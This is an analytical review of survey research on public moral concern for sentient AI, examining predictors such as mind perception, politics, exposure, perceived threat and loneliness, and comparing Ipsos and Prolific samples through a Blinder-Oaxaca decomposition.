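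Conservatives agree less than liberals that sentient AIs deserve respect, protection and rights, but they see at least as much mind in today's machines and report about as much concern for companion robots, language algorithms and other AIs. Politics and mind perception were also only weakly correlated (−0.05) in the earlier waves. Liberals' greater willingness to protect sentient AI therefore does not come from seeing more mind in machines. Pauketat and colleagues point to research in which liberals rely more on moral values of care and fairness and extend moral consideration more widely, including to nonhumans. That would fit these results, as would the simpler explanation that conservatives are less supportive of rights campaigns and global bans of any kind.

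Older people showed less concern on all four outcomes in the table. This follows from the sign of age's contribution, because the national sample was slightly older than the Prolific one. The result agrees with the comparison of generations in the 2022 survey.

The method cannot show whether gender predicts moral concern, because the two samples had almost the same share of women. The best available evidence on gender is from *World-Making*, where women rated the future importance of AI welfare 0.11 points higher than men on a five-point scale, after accounting for other traits. Non-religious people in the same survey expected more cruelty towards AIs (by 0.20 points) and saw more need for advocacy on their behalf (by 0.12). These gaps are too small to predict an individual's answers.

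The 2021 results for education and income call for extra caution because the researchers had trouble filling some of those quotas and therefore recommended weighting the data. Education later predicted none of the six forecasts in *World-Making*, and income predicted only one.

### Forecasts of a world with sentient AI

*World-Making* reports the most detailed set of coefficients from AIMS, but its outcomes are respondents' forecasts. Respondents imagined a future in which sentient AIs are widespread and answered six questions about it on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Three questions about treatment covered whether people exploit the AIs for labour, treat them cruelly and use them as research subjects. Three about social issues covered whether AI welfare is an important issue, whether advocacy for AI rights is necessary, and whether it is important to reduce the percentage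 of sentient AIs that are unhappy.

The table shows the standardised coefficients from six apparently unweighted regressions, with bold for those that remain significant after correction.

| | Labour exploitation | Cruelty | Research use | Welfare an issue | Advocacy necessary | Reducing unhappiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 3.25 | 2.79 | 3.43 | 2.94 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| Variance explained | 12% | 22% | 15% | 35% | 40% | 27% |
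| Mind perception | **.15** | **.14** | **.21** | **.20** | **.18** | **.20** |
| Anthropomorphism | **.13** | **.18** | **.12** | **.21** | **.21** | **.21** |
| Techno-animism | **.09** | **.19** | .03 | **.20** | **.26** | **.15** |
| Conservatism | **−.07** | **−.07** | **−.06** | **−.09** | **−.11** | **−.11** |
| Age | **.09** | .04 | **.06** | **.07** | **.09** | .04 |
| Exposure to AI | .05 | .04 | **.12** | **.10** | **.10** | .04 |

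The questions about treatment are purely about what respondents expect, which may differ from what they want. Someone who cares deeply about AI may expect factories to exploit it, and someone who thinks AI rights are absurd may be sure that activists will campaign for them. The questions about whether advocacy is "necessary" and reducing unhappiness "important" sound more like value judgments, but respondents could also read them as predictions because the instructions were to describe "this future world."

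Many respondents seem to have taken the social issue questions at least partly as value judgments. The same predictors account for 27 to 40 percent of the variance on those three questions but only 12 to 22 percent on the three about treatment, as would be expected if mind perception and related predictors predict moral attitudes better than they predict forecasts. The last three columns are therefore more relevant to moral concern, though a direct question about it would be better.

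The same traits are associated with expecting cruelty and with expecting welfare to matter, and the six forecasts all correlate positively with one another (0.41 to 0.80). One possible reason is that people who foresee more cruelty see more need for advocates. Another is that respondents differ in how seriously they take the whole scenario. Someone who finds sentient AI ridiculous might answer every question near "not at all", including those about cruelty, since nobody can be cruel to a machine that feels nothing. Such a person would also score low on mind perception, anthropomorphism and techno-animism, which alone would produce positive coefficients across the table.

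Yes-saying is a less convincing explanation here, because it should also raise the correlations between the forecasts and the agreement items on threat and bans, which range from 0.00 to −0.18. The response format could still play some part. Respondents answered the forecasts and all three of the strongest predictors with sliders, and some people habitually drag a slider further than others.

The age results in *World-Making* conflict with the finding that older people show less concern. Older respondents were more likely to say that AI welfare would be an important issue and that advocacy would be necessary, and they also expected more exploitation. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that younger people may be more optimistic about the moral future, or that older people, having seen more of history, expect its oppressive patterns to continue. Under either explanation, older people would see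 more need for advocates without caring more about AI themselves.

The controls may also matter. These regressions compare older and younger people who see equal amounts of mind in AI, but in the 2024 data, older people saw less. Controlling for mind perception removes that difference and could turn a negative association with age positive, as in the social norms example.

### Beliefs compared with demographics

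In these regressions, beliefs about machine minds matter far more than who the respondent is. For the question about reducing unhappiness, moving from very liberal to very conservative goes with a drop of about 0.5 points on the five-point answer scale. Moving from the bottom to the top of the scale goes with a rise of about 1.0 points for mind perception, 0.9 for anthropomorphism and 0.7 for techno-animism. These three traits tend to occur together, and a person at the top of all three scales would score about 2.6 points higher than a person at the bottom of all three.

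Variance explained can be divided up in a similar way. In an ordinary regression, multiplying each predictor's standardised coefficient by its correlation with the outcome and adding up the products gives R squared. For the need for advocacy, the products are

| Predictor | Coefficient | Correlation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-animism | .26 | .55 | .143 |
| Anthropomorphism | .21 | .55 | .116 |
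| Mind perception | .18 | .51 | .092 |
| Exposure to AI | .10 | .34 | .034 |
| Conservatism | −.11 | −.14 | .015 |

The first three predictors together account for 0.35 of a total of about 0.40. Their combined share is reliable, but the split among them means little because they overlap so much. Politics, the only demographic trait that predicted all six forecasts, contributes between one and two percentage points.

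The comparison favours predictors that are closest to the outcome. If being young makes people readier to see minds in machines, and seeing minds makes them care, the regression assigns that part of the effect of age to mind perception. Demographics are also at a disadvantage because they don't share wording with the outcome. When demographics were entered first in the 2022 survey, they explained 13 percent of the variance in moral exclusion, which is a fairer estimate of their predictive value than one or two points.

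### What exposure to AI might mean

Exposure is the AIMS predictor most relevant to changing people's minds because, unlike age, what people read can be influenced. Pauketat and colleagues conclude from the 2021 wave that narratives and information about sentient AI may shape public opinion more than owning devices does.

The measure does not quite support that contrast. The AIMS researchers call it exposure to AI narratives, but it averages a question about how often people interact with "AI or robotic devices that respond to you" with one about stories, films, news, product descriptions and academic papers. The two answers correlate at 0.57, and only separate coefficients could show which question is the predictor.

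An association with ownership was also harder to detect. Ownership was a yes-or-no question, which picks up less variation than a frequency scale, and its coefficient compares owners and non-owners who interact with AI equally often. Someone who owns a robot but never uses it may well have the same opinions as someone without one. In the pooled data, ownership had small positive coefficients (0.03 to 0.05) for all six forecasts. Four were significant before correction and none after it, so a weak association is more plausible than none.

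If the association with exposure is real, it could arise because stories lead people to care about AI, because people who already care seek out stories, or because a general enthusiasm for technology leads to both.

The correlation between exposure and expecting AI welfare to be an important issue is 0.33, but the coefficient for exposure is only 0.10 in a regression that also includes mind perception, anthropomorphism and techno-animism. This could be because stories persuade people that machines have minds, or because people who believe in machine minds enjoy the stories. The addition of mind perception as a predictor probably also explains why exposure predicted only three of six forecasts in *World-Making*, compared with seven of nine in the 2021 analysis.

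The associations with threat and caution are more informative. In the pooled data, people who read and watched more about AI felt slightly less threatened by it and were slightly less supportive of bans (both correlations are −0.08). Much science fiction casts AI as a villain, and Pauketat and colleagues observe that the news coverage after ChatGPT focused on the dangers, so the heaviest consumers should have felt more threatened if they had absorbed the message. They look more like enthusiasts than people whom the stories have persuaded, although some stories could arouse sympathy without fear.

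The fan identity results were similar. In the 2023 supplement, people who identified more strongly as science fiction fans trusted AI more, felt more positive about it and showed more concern for its treatment.

The timing of the questions could also inflate the association. AIMS respondents report their exposure near the end of the survey, after dozens of items about AI and suffering. By then, people who have become interested in the topic may remember more articles and films than people who are bored. Some people also overstate their knowledge. The 2023 supplement asked respondents which AI companies and products they had heard of, and included three decoy names, such as "Talos Systems", among the real ones. An easy test would be to check whether exposure still predicts concern among people who did not claim to know the decoys.

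Trends over time offer another check, since contact with AI has grown. These are the percentages in the national samples.

| Experience | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a conversation with an AI | 16% | 20% | 29% |
| Talked about AI with family or friends | 25% | 29% | 34% |
| Read about AI ethics | 17% | 19% | 15% |
| Own an AI or robotic device | 30% | 29% | 29% |
| None of the listed experiences | 59% | 54% | 48% |

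If exposure raised concern, the expected rise in concern between 2021 and 2023 would be tiny. Each additional point of exposure is associated with 0.09 more points on the question about AI welfare. Even if the average American's exposure had risen by half a point over that period, the expected change would be about 0.05, roughly the standard error of the change between the two waves. The lack of change in answers to the general moral items therefore doesn't rule out an effect of the size the regressions suggest.

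These results and later ones make a large effect of exposure unlikely. According to the title of the Sentience Institute's 2026 report on its more recent polling, people had become more worried about AI and cared less about its welfare. In 2024, the Prolific sample reported more exposure than the national one but less moral concern. In both cases, something else must have outweighed any positive effect of exposure.

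Surveying the same people repeatedly would show whether exposure or concern comes first, and randomly assigning stories to people would come closer to establishing the cause. Pauketat's summary lists the effects of AI narratives among the Institute's research projects for 2025. The Institute also ran another AIMS wave and a supplement that year, but the summary reports no predictor results from any of this work.

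## Closeness to AI, threat from AI and people's own social ties

People may have less sympathy for AI if they fear it and more if they see it as close to humans. AIMS can only partly test these ideas. Its questions on social integration include three items on threat, one on whether AI should be subservient, and eleven ratings of how connected different kinds of AI are to humans. But in the 2021 analysis, Pauketat and colleagues used demographics and psychological traits to predict responses on threat and subservience, and did not use either to predict moral concern. The evidence on how threat and subservience relate to moral concern therefore comes mainly from correlations that don't control for other traits.

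### Threat and subservience

The first threat item is "Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally", and the other two make the same statement about people in the USA and about future generations. In 2021, 69 percent of respondents with an opinion agreed about future generations, while worry about personal harm was weaker. Answers to the three items are closely related (Cronbach's alpha is 0.90). "May be harmful" is a low bar, since most people would presumably say the same of cars.

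The researchers adapted these three items from work on environmental threats, and all are about harm. None covers identity threat, the sense that AI makes humans less distinctive, so AIMS can't test the link between identity threat and moral concern found in the 2022 survey. As Pauketat and colleagues summarise that survey, realistic threat predicted less support for policies protecting AI welfare, whereas moderate identity threat went with more moral inclusion and more support for AI rights.

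The subservience item reads "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans". The 2021 report gives agreement as 80 percent, but Anthis and colleagues give 76 percent for the same wave and 85 percent for 2023, and report a p-value of 0.006 for the rise. Comparing the percentages, using the effective sample sizes and leaving out the roughly 14 percent without an opinion, gives a p-value of about 0.01 if agreement started at 80 percent and far below 0.001 if it started at 76. The correct 2021 figure is therefore probably 80 percent, although the published test may have used the full range of answers instead of percentages.

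Some people want machines to obey and also want people to treat them well. Of all respondents in 2021, including those with no opinion, about 69 percent endorsed subservience and about 62 percent agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, so at least 31 percent must have agreed with both. In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that endorsing subservience was not clearly related to moral attitudes or to attitudes about risk. In 2021 it had been associated with feeling threatened, so the link between fear and wanting control is not entirely stable.

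Older people are more likely to want AI to be subservient. In regressions on demographics and experience with AI, Anthis and colleagues found standardised coefficients for age of 0.17 in the two main waves and 0.15 in the supplement. Conservatives felt more threatened (0.14 in the main waves). People who read or watched more about AI felt less threatened (−0.15 in the supplement) and showed more moral concern. Shared predictors like this can make threat and concern negatively correlated even if neither affects the other.

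### What the overlapping circles measure

Respondents choose among seven degrees of overlap for each kind of AI. Pauketat and colleagues report that in 2021, moral concern tended to rise with perceived connection. In the 2022 survey, people who saw more overlap between humans and AI also excluded AI less, though the coefficient was small.

That finding could mean that people who see more connection care more, or that the kinds of machine that seem more connected get more concern. The second reading can be checked against the published results for 2023, in which Anthis and colleagues sorted the eleven kinds into seven tiers of moral concern, with 1 the highest. Neighbouring kinds in the same tier did not differ significantly.

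| Kind of AI | Connectedness to humans (1 to 7) | Tier of moral concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI personal assistants | 3.75 | 3 |
| Human-like companion robots | 3.68 | 2 |
| Complex language algorithms | 3.66 | 4 |
| Exact digital copies of human brains | 3.66 | 1 |
| AI video game characters | 3.54 | 7 |
| Factory production robots | 3.43 | 5 |
| Animal-like companion robots | 3.42 | 3 |
| Virtual avatars | 3.37 | 6 |
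| Human-like retail robots | 3.36 | 3 |
| Cleaning robots | 3.32 | 6 |
| Exact digital copies of animals | 3.20 | 3 |

Anthis and colleagues call the rankings of eleven kinds of machine by connection and by concern similar, with some distinctions. The rank correlation is only about 0.34, which could easily be due to chance with so few items. Video game characters rank fifth for connection but last for concern, while copies of animals rank last for connection but fairly high for concern.

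Respondents barely distinguish between kinds of machine when they choose circles to rate connectedness. The highest and lowest average ratings differ by 0.55 points, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The kind of machine accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance in connectedness ratings, compared with about 5 percent in ratings of moral concern. Most of the variation comes from differences between respondents, or from other differences among a single respondent's answers.

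The word "connected" is also ambiguous. If respondents understood it as resemblance, a copy of a human brain should rank first by a wide margin. Personal assistants rank first, which suggests that many respondents were thinking about how much people use a machine or talk to it. Others may have been thinking of emotional attachment. Because some respondents were not rating likeness, a correlation between connection and concern is weak support for the theory that people care about whatever seems like themselves.

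### Why threat can point both ways

*World-Making* gives the most detailed figures on threat, but its six forecasts are only indirect evidence about moral concern. People who felt more threatened expected more cruelty towards AIs (a standardised coefficient of 0.05) but saw less need for advocacy on AIs' behalf (−0.06). Threat did not significantly predict the other four forecasts.

This combination looks strange at first, since more cruelty would seem to call for more advocates, but it makes sense if threatened people expect humans to treat AI harshly and don't think this would be much of a wrong. Pauketat and colleagues similarly suggest that threatened people may dismiss the moral status of future AIs. Someone who expects a war with machines could also forecast cruelty simply because wars are cruel.

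The raw correlations are rather different from the coefficients. Threat has almost no correlation with expecting cruelty (−0.01) and a clearer negative one with the need for advocacy (−0.18). They differ from the coefficients because people who feel more threatened also differ on the other predictors in the regression. Threat's correlation with an outcome equals its own coefficient plus, for each other predictor, that predictor's coefficient multiplied by its correlation with threat. Each of these contributions can be calculated from the published figures.

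| Source of the correlation with threat | Expecting cruelty | Need for advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Threat itself | .05 | −.06 |
| Mind perception, anthropomorphism and techno-animism | −.06 | −.08 |
| Support for bans | .02 | −.01 |
| Politics and exposure to AI | −.02 | −.03 |
| Total | −.01 | −.18 |

This calculation leaves out the remaining demographic traits, but its totals match the published correlations, so those traits can't matter much. The contributions cancel out for cruelty but all point in the same direction for advocacy, where nearly half of the correlation arises because people who feel threatened by AI see fewer minds and spirits in machines.

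Whether that part counts as an effect of threat depends on the causal order. If fear makes people deny that machines have minds, then controlling for mind perception hides part of the effect of fear. If people who see no mind in AI are more afraid of it for some other reason (a mindless machine might seem harder to reason with), then the smaller coefficient is closer to the true effect. Either way, the association is modest. With other predictors held fixed, people at the top of the seven-point threat scale score about 0.3 points lower on the five-point advocacy question than people at the bottom.

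### Is there a trade-off between fear and concern?

In their 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues raised the possibility that growing attention to the dangers of AI reduces moral consideration for it. News coverage of AI risk may be necessary, but they worried that if it has this effect, future sentient AIs could end up like farmed animals, which get little protection even though people acknowledge that they can suffer.

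The best evidence for the trade-off comes from the 2023 supplement. Perceived existential risk, caution about AI development and perceived threat correlated positively with one another. So did a second group of attitudes: seeing mind in large language models, concern about how people treat them and other AIs, positive emotions towards AI, and trust in it. The two groups correlated negatively. Support for a bill of rights for sentient AIs was associated with the attitudes in the second group.

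A trade-off between fear and sympathy is one possible explanation for the negative correlation between the two clusters, but they could also be opposite ends of a general attitude, from liking AI to disliking it. Trust and positive emotions are not moral concern, and a person who trusts AI will almost by definition feel less threatened by it. The shared predictors also fit this explanation, since a general enthusiasm for technology would produce some of the negative correlation even if fear displaced no sympathy.

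The main AIMS waves provide weaker evidence that more caution goes with less moral consideration. The supplement's report describes each wave as suggesting this link, but in 2021 the two were uncorrelated except on two forecasts. More cautious respondents expected AI welfare to be a less important issue in the future and advocacy to be less necessary. These correlations are small in the pooled data from 2021 and 2023 (−0.11 and −0.14).

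A change in wording may explain why the supplement found a clearer pattern. Its treatment items omit the word "sentient", so answers depend more on whether respondents think AI can feel anything, and people who feel threatened by AI tend to see less mind in it. The supplement also asked about risk and safety before moral treatment, and having just been reminded of extinction may have made respondents less concerned about AI welfare. Nobody can separate these explanations using the published correlations alone. Yes-saying works in the opposite direction and may have hidden part of a real trade-off in 2021.

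Changes over time do not settle the question either. Support for policies protecting AI welfare fell slightly, but not significantly, between 2021 and 2023. In the analysis by Anthis and colleagues, moral concern for most kinds of AI rose along with perceived threat, the opposite of what a simple trade-off would produce. One explanation is that ChatGPT made AI seem both more dangerous and more like something with a mind. In the Sentience Institute's 2026 report, worry about AI rose and care for it fell, which fits the trade-off better, but two national trends can move in opposite directions for unrelated reasons.

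One comparison goes against the idea that people who see less risk from AI feel more moral concern for it. Prolific users surveyed in 2024 perceived lower risks from AI than the national sample but also showed less moral concern. Pauketat and colleagues found both differences even after controlling for demographics.

An experiment could do better by randomly assigning people to read about AI risks or about something equally alarming but unrelated, such as a pandemic, since otherwise a bad mood alone might explain the result. Researchers would need to show that the AI text increased perceived threat and that it reduced moral concern more than the other text did. They would also have to measure mind perception separately, because an article about a scheming AI makes it look dangerous but also suggests it has goals and perhaps feelings. The article could therefore lower concern through fear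 and raise it through perceived mind, and the two effects could cancel out to an average of zero. Ideally, some participants would read about harm from people misusing AI, which is frightening but doesn't portray the machine as an enemy.

Such a study would have to be large. If the frightening article raises threat by half a standard deviation, and the whole correlation of −0.18 between threat and seeing a need for advocacy is causal, the expected drop in the outcome is 0.09 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group, more than an entire AIMS wave. A null result from a few hundred participants would therefore be very weak evidence that threat has no effect. Even a clear drop measured a minute after people read the article might be gone a week later.

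### Loneliness and seeing minds in things

AIMS doesn't measure how close respondents are to other people, so the evidence on loneliness comes from other studies. In three studies published in 2008, Epley and colleagues tested their prediction that lonely people anthropomorphise more. In the first, lonelier people attributed more humanlike traits to gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls away from the sleeper. In the other two, making some participants feel lonely increased their readiness to believe in supernatural agents or to see supportive traits in pets. Jennifer Bartz and colleagues replicated the link with 178 people in 2016. They also found that reminding people of a close, supportive relationship made them anthropomorphise less. However, attachment anxiety, meaning a preoccupation with closeness and a fear of abandonment, was a stronger predictor than loneliness. If that is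 right, a survey that measures loneliness but not attachment anxiety may miss much of the effect, because many people have one without the other.

These studies measure whether people see minds in things, rather than moral concern. If loneliness were related to moral concern only through anthropomorphism, the relationship could be weak. For example, if loneliness correlated at 0.2 with anthropomorphism, and anthropomorphism at 0.5 with moral concern, loneliness would correlate at only 0.1 with moral concern. A survey needs nearly 800 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small.

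Loneliness might also produce survey answers that look like moral concern but reflect the respondent's own needs. A lonely person who depends on a chatbot has a strong reason to oppose switching it off, whether or not they think the chatbot would be worse off. Most survey items on AI rights do not record why respondents support those rights.

### Replika users and ChatGPT users

*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 101 users of Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or romantic partner, and 101 users of ChatGPT. All of them had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The researchers recruited them through Prolific and through user groups on Facebook, Reddit and Discord, and asked about their own chatbot and AI in general.

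The table shows average scores for some of the measures. The difference is in standard deviations and is positive where Replika users scored higher.

| Measure | ChatGPT users | Replika users | Difference | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concern for AI | 3.57 | 3.98 | 0.35 | .015 |
| Support for moral treatment of AI | 3.53 | 4.79 | 0.81 | below .001 |
| Support for AI rights | 3.32 | 4.24 | 0.62 | below .001 |
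| Caution about AI | 3.90 | 3.12 | −0.45 | .003 |
| Threat from AI | 4.41 | 3.85 | −0.26 | .063 |
| Similarity to own chatbot | 3.47 | 4.87 | 0.82 | below .001 |
| Techno-animism | 2.60 | 3.68 | 0.76 | below .001 |
| Anthropomorphism | 2.98 | 3.85 | 0.50 | below .001 |
| Depression | 3.09 | 4.30 | 0.37 | .022 |
| Loneliness | 3.31 | 4.26 | 0.30 | .060 |

Replika users showed more moral concern for AI on every measure, and the gap was larger for support for moral treatment than for moral concern itself. They were also less cautious about AI, though the difference in perceived threat was not quite significant. In the 2023 supplement, too, warmth towards AI went with less fear of it.

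The similarity measure includes overlapping circles, which respondents use to rate how connected they are to their own chatbot, whereas AIMS respondents rate how connected a kind of AI is to humans in general. Those who felt more similar to their chatbot also felt less threatened by AI as a whole, with correlations of −0.25 among ChatGPT users and −0.32 among Replika users. Manoli and colleagues controlled for anthropomorphism, techno-animism, AI literacy and general attitudes to AI, so a greater liking for technology does not fully explain the association. They describe results like this as possible evidence of a spillover from one chatbot to AI in general. The influence could equally run the other way, since people who are afraid of AI are unlikely to get close to a chatbot.

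The same problem affects the comparison between the two groups. Replika users may care more about AI because they have spent months talking to a companion, or people who already believe in machine spirits may be more likely to download Replika. Replika users were also almost eight years older on average and had less education and lower incomes. Many came from online communities devoted to the product, which may attract its most attached users.

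Loneliness can't explain much of the difference in support for moral treatment. Replika users were somewhat lonelier, but the gap was not significant after correction. Even if loneliness correlated at 0.3 with support, a loneliness gap of 0.30 standard deviations would account for only 0.09 of the 0.81 standard deviation difference in support. The much larger gaps in techno-animism and anthropomorphism are more likely explanations, although loneliness could have contributed to those gaps.

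People can feel close to a chatbot without believing that it has a mind. The researchers interviewed 15 Replika users and 15 ChatGPT users, and found people who were deeply attached to their chatbots but denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities such as sentience. In the survey, most Replika users did not think that AI was already sentient, though 28 percent did, compared with 9 percent of ChatGPT users.

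Other research on companion chatbots tends to focus on their effects on users. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), for instance, gave a three-item loneliness scale to 18 users of apps such as Replika and Character.ai. The scale helps describe the people interviewed, but it would be of little use as a predictor, because with 18 people only a correlation of about 0.47 or more would be statistically significant.

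There appears to be no published survey that directly tests whether loneliness, or people's connection to other humans, is related to moral concern for AI. Manoli and colleagues come closest, because they measured both in the same people. Their main analyses compare the two groups of users and relate opinions about a chatbot to opinions about AI in general. They don't report the correlation between loneliness and concern, but their data are public, so anyone could calculate it. With 202 heavy users, the margin of error would be about ±0.14, small enough to detect a moderate correlation but not the weak one expected from the theory. Adding a short loneliness scale to a national survey, ideally with a few questions on attachment anxiety, would be a cheap way to find out.

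## How results differ between two sources of respondents

Nearly all the American results above come from volunteers on either Ipsos-led panels, which AIMS uses, or Prolific, where Pauketat and Anthis recruited participants for their 2022 trait survey. In November and December 2024, Pauketat and colleagues asked the AIMS questions of 1,099 adults from the Ipsos-led panels and 1,510 from Prolific. They used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex and race or ethnicity, and weighted the Prolific answers on those three traits. The two weighted samples still differed significantly on 82 percent of the items.

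With samples of this size, a difference of about four percentage points is statistically significant, so the 82 percent figure measures how common the differences were, not how large. Some were large enough to matter for policy. For example, support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 66 percent in the Ipsos sample and 57 percent on Prolific.

| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Politics (1 very liberal, 5 very conservative) | 3.14 | 2.83 |
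| Not religious | 22% | 36% |
| Did not finish high school | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Had a conversation with an AI | 29% | 64% |
| Work with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Think sentient AI exists | 17% | 11% |
| Think sentient AI does not exist | 45% | 64% |
| Think sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |

Prolific respondents showed less moral concern for AI than Ipsos respondents, even though they were more liberal and had far more experience with AI, two traits associated with more support for treating sentient AI well. Pauketat and colleagues ran a weighted regression with respondent source as the only predictor (0 for Ipsos, 1 for Prolific), so the coefficient is the difference between the two weighted averages. For AI Moral Concern, the index that averages ratings of eleven kinds of machine, the coefficient was −0.431 (standard error 0.038).

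Prolific users scored about 0.45 standard deviations lower on this index, judging by the published t-statistic. They also scored lower on the other five indices compared, but only by 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations. They were less likely to think that sentient AI exists but more likely to think it possible, so their lower scores can't simply come from ruling out machine minds.

### Splitting the gap in two

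Pauketat and colleagues used a Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition to estimate how much of each gap came from differences in who the respondents were. Economists often use this method to study pay gaps, for example to estimate how much of the gap between men's and women's earnings is associated with differences in schooling or experience and how much remains.

The first step is to fit a separate regression in each sample. With one trait, x, each regression is a line with an intercept a and a slope b. A regression line always passes through the point where both variables are at their averages, so the average concern in each sample is

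Ipsos: ȳᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢx̄ᵢ

Prolific: ȳₚ = aₚ + bₚx̄ₚ

The second step is to subtract one from the other and rearrange the result. If b̄ is the average of the two slopes and m is the midpoint between the two trait averages, then

ȳᵢ − ȳₚ = b̄(x̄ᵢ − x̄ₚ) + [(aᵢ − aₚ) + m(bᵢ − bₚ)]

The term before the square brackets is the explained part, the gap one would expect if the samples differed in how much of the trait they had but shared the same regression line. The part in brackets is unexplained. With several traits, each has its own term, and the explained part is the sum of these terms. This calculation averages the two samples' slopes, and using the Ipsos slopes alone could give a different split.

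For AI Moral Concern, the unweighted averages were 2.94 for Ipsos and 2.51 for Prolific, a gap of 0.43 points. Measured characteristics explained 4.3 percent of the gap, or about 0.02 points, leaving 0.41 points unexplained. The same calculation for all six indices follows.

| Index | Gap (Ipsos minus Prolific) | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Moral Concern | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
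| AS Treatment | 0.19 | −0.23 | 0.42 |
| Pro-AS Activism | 0.23 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Mind Perception (0 to 100) | 4.99 | −2.21 | 7.20 |
| AS Caution | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Perceived Threat | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.35 |

For AS Treatment, the explained part is negative. Based on their measured characteristics, Prolific users should have scored 0.23 points higher than the Ipsos sample, but they scored 0.19 lower. Adjusting for those characteristics widens the gap from 0.19 to 0.42, which is why the published table reports that outside factors explain 220 percent of the original gap.

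Pauketat and colleagues attribute the unexplained part of the difference between the samples to "factors external to the model", which is slightly too narrow. The unexplained part also includes differences in how strongly each predictor is related to concern. If politics predicted concern in one sample but not in the other, that difference would count as unexplained even though the researchers had measured politics.

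### More exposure but less concern

Exposure to AI makes a negative contribution to the gap in AI Moral Concern. Averaging the two exposure questions gives 1.33 for Ipsos and 1.74 for Prolific. The slope is positive, at about 0.09 points of concern per point of exposure, so the contribution is

0.09 × (1.33 − 1.74) = −0.04

or −9.1 percent of the gap, using unrounded figures. Prolific users' greater exposure should have put them 0.04 points ahead. They were 0.43 behind, so other differences must account for 0.47 points.

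Ignoring the other traits, moral concern would be roughly 2.82 + 0.09 × exposure in the Ipsos sample and 2.35 + 0.09 × exposure in the Prolific sample, so Prolific respondents would score about 0.47 points lower at the same level of exposure. Within each sample, people with more exposure would show more concern, but the Prolific sample would show less concern on average despite having more exposure. Someone who compared only the two averages would wrongly conclude that more exposure goes with less concern.

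Only the average slope can be calculated from these figures, so the slope in one sample could be zero or negative. Slopes of 0.19 and −0.01 would give the same contribution as two slopes of 0.09.

The total of 4.3 percent also combines positive and negative contributions that partly cancel out. The six contributions that Pauketat and colleagues list for AI Moral Concern (age, sex, income, politics, exposure and experiences with AI) add up to −8.4 percent, so the remaining characteristics must contribute about +12.7 percent.

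The income data look odd, with only 6 percent of the Prolific sample reporting $100,000 or more, compared with 47 percent of the Ipsos sample. In an earlier survey by Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, 18 percent of Prolific users reported family incomes that high. Perhaps one AIMS sample reported personal income and the other household income. This uncertainty hardly affects the result for AI Moral Concern, where income contributes 3.4 percent, but it casts doubt on income's −31 percent contribution to the AS Treatment gap.

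### Missing traits and practised survey takers

The unexplained gap could come from traits missing from the decomposition, which covered demographics and experience with AI but not beliefs about machine minds. Prolific users scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on mind perception. If mind perception correlates with moral concern at 0.5, this difference would account for about 0.11 standard deviations of the 0.45 gap, though why Prolific users see less mind in machines would still need explaining.

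Personality also differs between sources. Douglas and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 496 Prolific users and to 575 people recruited by the survey company Qualtrics through other platforms. Prolific users scored much higher on openness to experience (3.92 compared with 3.35 on a five-point scale), even after the researchers controlled for demographics. But openness did not predict moral exclusion of AI in the 2022 survey, so it is unlikely to explain why results differ between the sources.

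No single trait is likely to explain the rest of the gap, which is about 0.43 standard deviations. Even a trait as strongly related to concern as substratism was in the 2022 survey (a coefficient of 0.48) would have to differ by 0.9 standard deviations between the samples to account for it. A combination of smaller differences seems more plausible.

Practice at taking surveys could be one reason the results differ. In the study by Douglas and colleagues, the median Prolific user had taken 170 surveys in the past year, compared with 50 for the Qualtrics respondents. The recruitment rules exaggerate this difference, because the researchers accepted only Prolific users who had completed at least 100 surveys and could not set such a rule on Qualtrics. Someone who has answered hundreds of questionnaires may find a question about the moral standing of cleaning robots less striking and answer it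 with less emotion. People who work with AI may also have seen enough of its mistakes to doubt that it feels anything.

These are guesses, but the first is easy to check. Prolific tracks how many studies its users have completed, so researchers could test whether experienced users show less concern than newcomers.

### Careless answers and yes-saying

The explanations so far assume that people read the questions, but some respondents in opt-in surveys don't. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analyses a Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024, when the AIMS comparison was also under way. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station. Eighteen percent failed at least one of four such trap questions, and 7 percent answered "yes" to at least ten of fifteen other yes-or-no questions. In a similar Pew test in 2023,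 8 percent of respondents in opt-in samples answered "yes" very often, compared with only 1 to 2 percent in panels recruited at random.

A few people like this can greatly inflate a rare belief. Suppose that 11 percent of attentive people think sentient AI exists, as on Prolific, and that 7 percent of a sample says yes to everything. The survey would then find

0.93 × 11 + 7 = 17 percent

which happens to be the Ipsos figure. Pew Research Center points to studies in which insincere respondents made surveys overestimate how many people had ingested bleach to protect themselves against COVID-19.

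The match between the Ipsos figure and 17 percent suggests that some respondents may have said yes regardless of the question, but most Ipsos respondents did not say yes to everything. They were less likely than Prolific users to say that they owned a smart device or worked with AI. Only 4 percent said they had directly witnessed robot abuse, so at most 4 percent could have claimed every experience on the list. AIMS also removes people who fail an attention check, whereas the Pew survey deliberately kept everyone.

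Ipsos respondents scored higher on all six indices, including both moral concern and perceived threat, even though people who feel more threatened by AI tend to show less moral concern for it. A tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content could produce that pattern. But this tendency should most affect the indices where people agree or disagree with statements, and the gaps on those are only 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations. The gap is 0.45 on AI Moral Concern, where people rate how much concern they should show.

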